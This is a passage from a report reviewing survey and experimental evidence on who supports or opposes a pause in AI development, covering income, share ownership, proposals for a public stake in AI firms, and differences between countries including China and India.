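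Managers who saw the displacement video became less keen to adopt AI or recommend it. About two in three of them scored below the average of the managers who saw the neutral video, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect. They also planned to employ fewer people, though this effect was about half the size. They seem to have become more cautious in general, since managers thinking about how to replace staff with software would probably have wanted more AI.

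The productivity video had no significant effect on average. More than 70% of the managers had felt positive about AI before they saw any video, so they probably already believed most of what it showed. The video did make some managers keener to recommend AI, mostly those whose teams used it little. Good news about productivity therefore seems to work as pressure mainly on people who haven't yet used AI much. But slower adoption in offices is not a pause, and at most would reduce the income that AI companies spend on their next models. Merritt and colleagues also measured only what managers intended to do straight after a short video.

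### Reassurance and first-hand use

Opponents of a pause can also try to reassure workers. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested such reassurance in February and March 2019 on 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and just over a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves. A randomly chosen group then read that technology also creates jobs, and that a study of several countries had found no net job losses from robots.

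The reassurance reduced concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and concern was still lower when the researchers surveyed people again. But it did not consistently change what people wanted the government to do. People who were already optimistic about technology became less supportive of intervention, and people with neutral views became somewhat more supportive. Pessimists' support did not change, even though their fear of rising unemployment had fallen the most.

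Calming people down may therefore do little to defeat a pause. The workers most likely to support one would be the pessimists, and reassurance didn't change their policy views. It might still help keep optimists opposed to a pause. But the policies studied were about labour markets in 2019, and a pessimist in 2026 has other reasons to want AI slowed, such as the danger of losing control of it, which news about robots and employment doesn't address.

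Using AI may persuade people more than reading about it does. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. Each did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to.

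People in the ChatGPT group did not become more afraid for their jobs. They were more likely to think that AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on its use. Yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues interpret this as sociotropic concern, or concern for society as a whole. In their view, people who found the tool useful expected to benefit from it but thought that others might not, and wanted the state to help those others.

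So a short session with the product moved people towards compensation and away from restriction. If that generalises, AI companies can weaken support for a pause without making any argument, because their customers already use their products. The change in views about the threat to humanity may matter more than anything about jobs. In the earlier example of two households, a small change in how likely a household thought a catastrophe was could reverse whether it gained from a pause.

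This result has limits. Everyone in the sample already had an account, so the experiment didn't include people who avoid AI, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. The ChatGPT of mid-2023 was also a fairly weak assistant. In the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, Haslberger acknowledges that workers may see more personal risk as AI gets more powerful and companies use it more widely. Hartley and colleagues' data from 2025 and 2026, in which the heaviest users were the most afraid, suggest that this may already have happened in the United States. Letting people watch a current model do their own job for a week would be a much better test than having them fix an email with an old one.

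### Exposed workers who expect to gain

Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint using observational and experimental data from Western Europe, argues that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to make them more productive and so improve their pay and prospects. People who expect to earn more have less use for redistribution, and Lall finds that workers in more exposed occupations are less likely to support redistribution or left-wing parties. Industrial robots were usually expected to have the opposite effect, because they mostly replaced the people who worked beside them.

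*The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* found that exposure to AI lowered support for redistribution when it came with complementarity, meaning that AI helps people do the job instead of doing it for them. The effect weakened over the past two decades. A surgeon and a translator may both have highly exposed jobs, but the surgeon still has to operate. A poll that groups them together could find no effect of exposure on opinion because their opposing views cancel out.

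A person can expect higher pay and a higher risk of dismissal at once, so Lall's hopeful Europeans don't contradict Hartley and colleagues' American workers, among whom exposure to AI goes with more fear. Exposed Americans put their risk of losing their jobs over two years about 5 percentage points higher than other workers did. If losing a job costs a year's pay, that extra risk costs 5% of a year's pay on average, and pay that was 2.5% higher in both years would make up for it. An exposed worker could reasonably be more nervous than other workers and still think that AI is good for her finances.

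Such a worker may oppose redistribution without opposing a pause. Self-interest gives her a reason to oppose a pause if she expects her gains to come from better models, but not if they come from the models she already uses. Lall's finding weakens the simple prediction because it means we can't assume that highly exposed workers feel threatened, though it doesn't show that they side with the AI companies.

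### People who work for AI companies

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 petition for a slower pace, and Jacob Coxon publicly denounced two former employers. AI company staff often depend on the same firm for their pay and savings, so if self-interest alone decided their views, almost all of them would oppose any slowdown.

The petition doesn't show what most employees think, because the signatories chose themselves and nobody counted the colleagues who read it and declined. It called for a slower pace rather than a pause, so someone could sign it and still, like Amodei, consider a pause undesirable. Signing didn't necessarily mean defying the boss either, since Anthropic and Altman also raised the idea of slowing down that summer. An employee takes a smaller risk by signing if the chief executive has said much the same thing, and may be following the executive's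 lead.

Still, they most likely signed because they believe the danger is real. They see what unreleased models can do before the public does. But some people join AI companies because they already think AI is dangerous and want to make it safer, so the job itself may not have caused their worry. Comparing employees with the public would not separate what people learned at work from why they took the job.

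The petition also made sense for someone who would never resign. An engineer who quits over the pace of development gives up her salary, and her employer can replace her and carry on. A limit that binds every company threatens her income much less, because her employer doesn't fall behind its rivals. She can therefore ask the government to slow every company down while she continues to train models. A factory owner might support a pollution law for the same reason, without shutting down her own factory first.

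The petition was about *automated* AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Its signatories, like translators and accounts clerks, might therefore be replaced by the next model. Unlike most clerks, though, they may own shares in the company that would profit from replacing them. If fear for their jobs was part of their motive, junior staff with few shares should have been more willing to sign than long-serving colleagues, whose shares could gain value even as their work disappeared.

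## Do income and wealth make people more resistant to a pause?

Higher-income Americans expect more good from AI than lower-income Americans do, but are about as likely to want more regulation of it. A survey that asked about a slowdown found no link between income and support for one. The effect of wealth is harder to judge because pollsters usually ask about income and rarely about assets.

Income is a poor measure of what someone would lose from a pause. A newly qualified surgeon may earn $300,000 a year but have debts and no assets. A retired farmer may have a small income and $2 million in land, which a pause would hardly devalue unless a data center developer wanted it. An engineer with her savings in a chipmaker's shares could lose more than either. If self-interest drives opposition to a pause, holdings that depend on AI should matter most, total wealth less, and income mainly because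 high earners tend to own more shares.

### Income and the good people expect from AI

In Quinnipiac University's April 2025 poll of 1,562 US adults, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 59% of those with household incomes under $50,000 thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 60% of those above $200,000 thought it would do more good than harm. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of the same title put the question to 1,397 adults. Both polls also asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI.

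| Household income | AI will do more good than harm in my daily life, 2025 | Same, 2026 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI, 2025 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26% | 26% | 69% | 74% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 36% | 38% | 74% | 74% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 49% | 37% | 72% | 77% |
| Over $200,000 | 60% | 52% | 65% | 75% |

The gap in optimism between the richest and poorest groups shrank from 34 points to 26 because the richest group became less hopeful. Households earning $100,000 to $200,000 lost even more optimism, and in 2026 they were no more hopeful than households earning half as much. The richest group is probably a small part of each sample, so its eight-point fall may be partly due to chance.

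Richer people may be more hopeful about AI because they use it more at work, rather than because they have more money. In the 2026 poll, 62% of workers in the top income group used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in the bottom group. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, a short session with ChatGPT made people expect more benefit from AI and want fewer government limits on it. If using AI at work explains high earners' optimism, a poorer household with a useful AI tool might become just as hopeful without earning any more.

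Worry about jobs differs less by income than optimism does. In an Economist/YouGov poll (2026) of 1,549 adult citizens in May, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. Quinnipiac University asked only employed people, and only about their own jobs. About three in ten were concerned in each of the three income groups below $200,000, compared with about two in ten above it.

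Neither question separates the chance of losing a job from the damage the loss would do, which is greater for a household without savings. Some of the extra worry among poorer households may therefore come from their lack of wealth, which neither poll measured.

### Expecting to gain and still wanting rules

Support for regulating AI barely changed with income in Quinnipiac University's polls, although it should fall as income rises if people judge regulation by what they expect AI to do for them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that support rose with income across seven countries, but that people who combined high incomes with degrees and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

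These findings are compatible because many people expect to gain from AI and also want rules for it. Among the richest Americans in the 2026 poll, 52% expected more good than harm from AI and 75% wanted more regulation. Those shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of the group gave both answers, more than half of the optimists. A lawyer who relies on AI every day, for example, has good reason to want someone to check that it is accurate and protects her clients' confidential information.

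The word "regulation" also covers rules with different purposes. Respondents who agree that AI needs regulating may be imagining a law that keeps dangerous models off the market, or clear standards that help companies sell more. That would explain why well-off professionals can support regulation and still put less weight on safety when they have to choose.

Poorer people may also hold back from supporting regulation, despite their fears, because they don't expect the government to protect them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support slowing or banning it, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The paper did not report whether this trust varied with income, so this explanation of poorer people's views is only a guess.

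The same survey's direct questions about the pace of AI are more useful. Bullock and colleagues questioned 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 and gave each two scores. The slowdown score averaged their views of public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The ban score averaged their support for banning the development of AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Such bans are close to a pause with no end date.

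Income did not predict the slowdown score. Higher earners supported bans very slightly more than others did, the opposite of what self-interest would suggest. Other things being equal, someone whose income was one standard deviation above average would rank at about the 53rd percentile in support for bans, compared with about the 72nd for someone equally far above average in how dangerous they thought AI was. Bullock and colleagues suggest that high earners may worry about what a more powerful technology would do to society.

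The estimates could miss part of income's effect because they compare people who encounter AI equally often. People who encountered it more often were less supportive of a slowdown. If high incomes lead people into jobs where they use AI, and using it makes them oppose limits, the estimates leave out that part of the effect. The answers also date from mid-2023, when few Americans had savings that visibly depended on AI.

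### Two experiments that gave people something to invest

In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) chose at random who would invest, so they could test how owning shares affects people's politics. Polls can't show this effect, because people who buy shares already differ from those who don't.

Margalit and Shayo describe their experiment in an article for VoxEU. They recruited about 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never invested in the stock market, and randomly chose 1,560 to receive £50 that they could invest repeatedly over six weeks. The main group traded shares in real companies such as Apple, Rolls-Royce and Siemens. For comparison, one group traded with pretend money, another traded assets whose value followed the results of American sports teams, and a control group received no investments. Margalit and Shayo measured everybody's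 social and political attitudes before and after, and ran this as a separate study.

People who traded moved to the right in their views on inequality, redistribution, personal responsibility and the role of luck in success. Among those who traded real shares with real money, the shift equalled 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. It was larger among people on the left. The shift had largely persisted when Margalit and Shayo surveyed people again a year later, even though the experiment involved only £50.

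Traders became more hostile to market regulation and taxes, but their views on spending for the unemployed did not change. Support for letting citizens invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose about 7.5 percentage points, from roughly 24% to 32%.

Margalit and Shayo found little evidence that it mattered how well people's investments had done. They also ruled out a deep change in how willing people were to take risks. They think trading made people more familiar with the market and so less distrustful of it. Trading with pretend money had no detectable effect, and trading sports assets had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, so both a real stake and real companies seem to have been necessary. This last inference is less certain than the others, because the difference between a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another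 can be due to chance.

In Israel, investing moved people towards the left. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly gave Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to likely voters before the 2015 election and rewarded them for trading actively for up to seven weeks. Although the voters received no political messages, they became more likely to vote in that election for parties that supported the peace process.

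Jha and Shayo conclude that trading made the voters more aware of what conflict could do to the economy as a whole and less opposed to concessions, and that the voters were not following a direct financial incentive. In this report's terms, they made a sociotropic judgement, prompted by a small personal stake. Gains may have played some part, though. Israeli shares performed better during the experiment, while people with Palestinian assets more often connected their investments with peace but took less interest in the experiment. The two kinds of asset had similar effects.

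### Whether AI shares would turn people against a pause

Nobody seems to have randomly given people AI shares and then measured their support for a pause, so these experiments are only indirect evidence of what would happen, and they point to different conclusions.

The English experiment suggests that trading shares would make people more opposed to a pause. People who traded shares became more hostile to market regulation, and a pause would severely restrict a market. But most of the companies in the experiment had little to do with AI. If the result carries over, owning shares in a brewer or a bank would also make people more sceptical of a pause, and the cause would be greater trust in markets rather than a wish to protect an investment.

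People who start trading shares and become more conservative about tax might not change their view of a pause. In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, conservatives supported a slowdown as much as liberals did and supported bans slightly more.

The Israeli result suggests that investing in AI could make people either more or less resistant to a pause. Voters who traded became more alert to a large danger to the economy, and investors in AI face two such dangers, a pause and a catastrophe that AI might cause. They will probably notice the danger from a pause more easily, because share prices react within minutes to news about regulation, while a small rise in the risk of catastrophe may never affect the value of their investments. But investors who do think about catastrophe have a financial reason to want it prevented, since it would destroy the rest of their savings as well.

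Most shareholders also behave differently from the people in these experiments, who had to trade. An American who owns AI companies through a retirement fund may not know which ones she owns and may check the balance only twice a year. If people change their minds by becoming familiar with markets, shares they ignore should have little effect on their views, and experienced investors should change little because they already know the market. The people most open to influence may be beginners who buy AI shares on their phones and check them daily, even though they own far less than the wealthy.

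If investment performance matters as little as Margalit and Shayo found, a fall in share prices would not by itself turn shareholders into supporters of a pause. But their participants had only £50 at stake, and a person with half her retirement savings in AI companies might react very differently to a loss.

### What professional investors say

People who invest for a living are more hopeful about AI than the public, but many want limits on it. Just Capital, a nonprofit that promotes responsible business, has surveyed both groups several times. Its *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) found that 80% of 98 investors and analysts expected AI to have a positive net effect on society, compared with 58% of 2,052 US adults. Yet 62% of the investors rated safety and security as a top concern, compared with 53% of the public. In a later survey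 (Just Capital, 2026), 79% of institutional investors and 59% of the public thought that AI needed more oversight than social media had received.

These investors do not seem to have had a pause in mind. In the 2025 survey, they worried mostly about disinformation and malicious use, and only 12% ranked loss of control among the two most threatening risks. They favoured rules such as labels for AI-generated content, and were less keen than the public on taxing AI profits or extending support for displaced workers. An investor worried about disinformation can want a lot of regulation without wanting AI companies to stop training models.

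In Semafor's *Investors vs. the public* (2025), Just Capital's chief executive, Martin Whittaker, argues that investors are acting in their own interests when they give companies "permission to focus on safety and social stability", because inequality and unrest eventually hurt investors too. That is plausible for someone whose investments span the whole economy, but less so for someone whose money is all in one AI company.

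The samples are weak evidence about wealth. The 98 people in the first survey had registered for a single investors' conference, and institutional investors manage other people's money. A survey by the asset manager Janus Henderson (2026) is better evidence because it covered 1,000 affluent and high-net-worth Americans. It found that 61% expected AI to improve their returns over five years and 67% worried about an AI bubble within twelve months, so many of them must have held both views. A pause might burst the bubble, so wealthy people could dread one even if they thought AI companies were overvalued.

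### Who should receive the gains

Americans are more likely to say that AI benefits shareholders (72%) than workers (32%), according to a survey of 1,000 adults in Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026). In a YouGov poll, 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains for everyone.

Just Capital (2025) reported in October 2025 that investors wanted most of the gains from AI to go to shareholders, while the public preferred lower prices, help for workers and spending on safety. By mid-2026 the two groups looked much closer. Reinvestment in workers was among the top three priorities of 67% of investors and 63% of the public, and only 46% of investors put shareholder returns in their top three. Investors may not have changed their minds, because Just Capital had recruited a different kind of investor, and an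 investor can list workers among three priorities while still wanting shareholders to get most of the money.

Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that support for giving everyone a direct financial benefit from AI was steady across income levels. An equal payment is worth far more to a household on $30,000 than to one on $300,000, and the richer household would probably pay more of the cost, so better-off supporters seem to be judging what is fair or good for the country rather than what benefits them most.

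A more radical proposal is almost as popular. Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) described the plan to 1,690 adults, telling a random half that it came from Sanders and the other half that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% when Sanders was named and 69% when he was not. It was largely even across income levels, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

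Much of the 69% support is weak, because respondents could not answer "don't know" and 48% of them supported the plan only somewhat. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) gives the effect of wording as a reason for caution, along with objections that the plan would violate property rights and discourage investment. The survey did not put those objections to respondents.

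### Whether a public stake would buy support for faster AI

Some AI leaders also want the public to own part of the industry. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that Sam Altman proposed an "American Equity Fund" in 2021. Large companies would have contributed shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and every adult would have received cash and stock. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told Sanders in June 2026 that the public should have equity in AI companies, though not as much as 50%.

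Giving every adult a stake in AI companies might weaken support for a pause because they would then lose money when the companies did. This fits a YouGov poll in which 55% of people who thought AI was likely to create gains for everyone were optimistic about its long-term effects. About four-fifths of all the optimists in the poll thought such gains were likely. But people may expect AI to benefit everyone because they already like it, in which case paying them a dividend would not create new optimists.

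The stake would also have to be large. In the earlier example, the household without shares gained $1,500 from a pause that removed a quarter of its job risk. If the pause cut the value of AI companies by 20%, a $7,500 stake would lose $1,500 and cancel that gain. A fund would need about $2 trillion to give a stake of that size to each of roughly 270 million American adults. Half the stock of the AI companies might be worth that much if the law counted companies such as Google among them. But if the household also thought a pause would make a catastrophe less likely, and valued this at $10,000, the stake would have to be $57,500 and the fund would need more than $15 trillion. A public stake could plausibly offset people's fears for their jobs, but it would probably not offset their fear of a disaster as well.

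Existing polling gives little sign that people who want a share of the profits want AI to go faster. In the Verasight survey, 81% of respondents would let the federal government block the release of a risky AI system and 69% supported the stock transfer, so at least half supported both. Some of them may have liked the transfer because it would take something from companies they distrust. In the survey, 37% thought AI companies do more harm than good, 27% thought the reverse, and only 12% said these companies had improved their personal finances.

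The form of the payment might matter. Most groups in Just Capital's poll preferred cash funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest leaned towards public ownership. In the English experiment, people changed their views after trading shares themselves, which neither a cheque nor a fund run by officials would let them do. Still, politicians defend pensions because voters notice them, and a yearly cheque with the fund's name on it could similarly remind people what they would lose in a pause. A pollster could test this cheaply by offering a random half of a sample an AI dividend before asking about a pause.

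If the fund's shares carried votes, its managers would also control half the votes in every large AI company and could press them to slow down without a new law. Whether they did would depend on who appointed them and whether the public cared more about the dividend or the dangers of AI.

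## How do views of a pause differ between countries?

About half of adults in six Western countries wanted a pause in September 2026, with little difference between the countries. The few surveys of Chinese respondents about a pause found support of about a third or less. But those surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and Chinese respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Nobody seems to have asked people in India or the Gulf states about a pause, so the best evidence there comes from questions about regulation and AI in general.

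### Six Western countries in September 2026

A Public First poll for Politico asked more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany whether AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because more powerful models would bring significant benefits. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% chose a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll. Support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report.

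Each country's figure has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the gap between two countries has a margin of about 3.1 points. The gap of nearly six points between Britain and Germany is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the 18-point gap between the 2023 polls of Americans.

People who choose a pause in a two-way question don't all want the same thing. In an Opinium poll of UK adults the same month, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful AI until safeguards were stronger, and another 18% wanted to stop its development altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The combined 55% is close to Politico's British figure, but a third of those people want more than a pause. Almost one in four respondents also said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of recent warnings. This is rare evidence of behaviour rather than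 opinion, although it is self-reported and most of them had only cut down.

Politico's poll also included a mild form of the rivalry argument. In several of the six countries, Digi24 reports, a majority would accept falling behind other countries if that meant developing AI more responsibly. Europeans would give up less than Americans by accepting this, because the European Union has almost no developers of leading models and is already behind. The interviews took place on 13–15 September, and Trump rejected a slowdown on the 13th, so the answers are a poor guide to what people will think after their leaders have spent months taking sides.

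### How a conjoint experiment works

Lundgren and Tallberg covered a wider range of countries in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked about regulation, but none of the rules they described would have halted AI development.

They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Here each package was a proposal for regulating AI, and one pair looked like this:

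| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where the rules apply | National level | International level |

Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI at work, in policing and in warfare, and the proposals' features changed at random in each pair. One choice doesn't show whether someone picked Proposal 1 because they care about safety, distrust technology firms or dislike international rules. But across the whole survey, safety proposals came from firms as often as from governments and were international as often as national, so if people picked them more often, safety itself must have been the reason.

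The method also makes people choose between proposals, which shows what they would give up. Their separate ratings of each proposal don't show this. Even the less popular features scored above the middle of the scale, so most respondents would have been happy with many kinds of regulation.

Respondents picked proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. This gap understates their preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When the purposes differed, respondents must have picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60.5% ≈ 56%). They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were about a quarter as strong.

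### Safety, innovation and international rules in seven countries

The overall result doesn't show the large differences between countries. The table also includes the average answer to a separate question on whether AI requires regulation, where 7 means strong agreement.

| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
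| China | 5.59 | Weakest, and could be due to chance | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | No clear preference | International |
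| India | 4.77 | Weak | No clear preference | International |

Among respondents in the seven countries, those in China agreed most that AI needs regulation and had the strongest preference for government rules, but they cared least whether the purpose of regulation was safety. They may well picture regulation as the state steering a growing industry. A pollster who asked only about regulation would rank China as the most cautious country, and would probably be wrong about how its people would respond to a pause.

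Random clicking pulls results towards 50–50, but it probably doesn't explain the weak preferences in India. The results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped respondents who had failed a question designed to catch people who weren't reading. In India 53% had failed it, and in China only 31%. A worse problem is that the Indian sample was far more educated than the country. Fifty-eight per cent had a high level of education and only 5% a low one, so Lundgren and Tallberg had to count some respondents as 17 people each to represent the population. Without such weights, the preference for safety is statistically clear in both India and China, so it probably exists among people who join online panels there, though farm workers who have never joined one may think differently.

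The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries where people did not favour international rules. This matters for a pause because the usual answer to the worry that China would race ahead is an agreement that binds both sides. Still, a proposal that combined safety, government authority and international rules did fairly well among American, Chinese and European respondents. Americans and Chinese people may not seek international rules for their own sake, but they don't seem to reject a proposal that includes them.

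Such a package also needs some trust between countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, the two countries on which a pause would most depend.

### Age, education and income matter within countries

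Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated how support for regulation varied among otherwise similar people in the same country. On the 7-point scale, people over 65 scored 0.60 points higher than people under 35. Highly educated people scored 0.66 higher than the least educated, and people with high incomes scored 0.62 higher than those with low incomes. People who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity scored 0.63 higher, and those who could answer three factual questions about AI scored 0.26 higher.

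Together, the first three differences put a retired, well-off graduate about 1.9 points above a young person with little education or money. The Chinese and Indian averages differ by only 0.8 points. Age, education and income can therefore predict someone's support for regulation better than their country does.

Occupation made no significant difference, nor did gender, left-right ideology, or trust in technology firms or the government. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in all kinds of work share the worry about losing jobs. They may be right, but their occupational groups were so broad that opposing views within each could have cancelled out.

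People were more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety over innovation, but this effect was 8.5 percentage points smaller among the 1,632 people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among the 6,446 people with none of those advantages. The first group's preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger.

Part of this gap may come from where the well-off respondents lived. Before weighting, 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample were high-income, compared with about 13% in each of the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. If the elite group contained many Indian and Chinese respondents, the group would care less about safety even if rich and poor people within each country agreed. Comparing rich and poor respondents within each country would settle this. The answer matters for a pause because well-off professionals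 are more likely than others to write laws and advise lawmakers.

### Chinese opinion on the 2023 letter

The Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, surveyed Chinese respondents about the open letter of March 2023. China Brief's *Survey* reports that 27.4% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. Far more respondents (90.81%) wanted every large model used in public-facing services to follow a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance.

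Respondents may have viewed the two kinds of pause differently partly because of who would have had to stop. No Chinese company had matched GPT-4 when the letter appeared, so the narrower pause would have held back American laboratories first and given Chinese ones time to catch up. A pause on all research would have stopped Chinese laboratories too. The survey can't show whether respondents considered this, and some may simply have thought the broader pause excessive.

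In April 2024, the China Brief article surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, about a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems. About 35% supported it, 43% opposed it and 21% were neutral or unsure. In Rethink Priorities' American poll a year earlier, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one.

More students opposed the pause than supported it, even though it was to be worldwide and would not have required China to stop while the United States continued. They seem to have doubted that AI was very dangerous. Eighty per cent thought it would do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. Still, 61% rejected the idea that AI would develop safely without cooperation with the United States.

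These students are a poor guide to the rest of China. They were young and highly educated, and many could expect good jobs in the AI industry. They also answered before nearly everything that has since made people worry, including the break-ins and warnings of 2026.

### What polls can show under censorship

Censorship can distort a poll because people may hide their opinions, or may answer honestly but have formed their opinions from one-sided news. Anonymity helps only with the first problem, and the students were not fully anonymous because they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid.

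The risk of dishonest answers depends on the question. Eighty-five per cent of the students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, but that figure could easily be too high, because disagreeing would have meant telling a stranger that the government should keep out of something. The question about a pause was safer in 2024, and the students' divided answers suggest that they did not feel obliged to take a particular side.

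The same question would be harder to interpret now. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. A respondent who has read this may think a question about a pause is really about loyalty.

Survey answers that go against the official mood are more informative, because people have less reason to invent them. China's state media are generally enthusiastic about AI, but when the research institute of Tencent, which develops AI, surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users, nearly 80% worried that AI would make their professional skills less valuable. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that younger respondents were more anxious about their occupations. Such worries have since become easier to express.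 According to Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem*, the State Council issued guidelines on 23 October telling local governments to be prudent about how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. The guidelines cover the use of AI, not the development of more capable models, so they don't make it any safer to support a pause.

Researchers could reduce the first problem with a list experiment. They would show a random half of the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "AI development should pause". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with, not which ones. If the first group agreed with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.85, about 35% of people would support a pause, and no one could tell who they were. This would not help with opinions that people sincerely hold because of the news they are allowed to read, but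 those opinions would still shape how the country responded to a proposed pause.

### Excitement about AI in 32 countries

Surveys of general attitudes to AI cover many more countries than polls on a pause do. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Worldwide, the two feelings were almost equally common, and people increasingly reported both. Attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since.

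Excitement about today's AI products is weak evidence that someone opposes a pause, especially if that person is also nervous. The Politico question listed "AI is already good enough" as a reason to pause, so someone could like current products and still support a pause.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports on a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. People in emerging economies trusted AI more, used it more and were more likely to think existing regulation was adequate. Differences in age and education did not explain this. The pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. People who think the current rules are good enough have less reason to want a pause, so support for one would probably be lower in these countries than in Europe, though this is a guess from answers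 to other questions.

### Four explanations for the differences

Stage of development fits only some of the differences between countries. People in poorer countries have more to gain from growth and may accept more risk to get it, which fits the weak preference for safety in India and China. But people favoured safety more clearly in Brazil and South Africa, which the World Bank puts in the same income category as China. Views also differ among rich countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative than people in five Western European countries. People in Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also rich, are unusually positive about AI.

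A country's place in the AI race explains its people's views of international rules better than their views of safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compare American and Chinese reluctance about international rules to attitudes to trade, which also depend on how well a country competes. But Americans preferred safety to innovation about as clearly as Germans did, even though the United States has far more to lose from slowing down. People may also misjudge who is ahead. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that respondents in 11 of those countries saw China as the leader. In Britain, Canada and France, at least 40% thought China was ahead of the United States. Arguments for protecting America's lead will mean little to people who think it is already gone.

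People who trust their government may feel protected and see no need for a pause, or they may be more willing to let it impose one. Across countries, trust seems to go with optimism. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that Southeast Asians were the most optimistic about AI and trusted their own governments most to regulate it. But in the survey by Bullock and colleagues, Americans who trusted their government were keener on limits, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no link within countries between such trust and support for regulation. Neither result fits the idea that trust itself makes people relaxed about AI, since trusting people would then be less keen on limits than others in their country. Something else probably makes some countries both trusting and optimistic.

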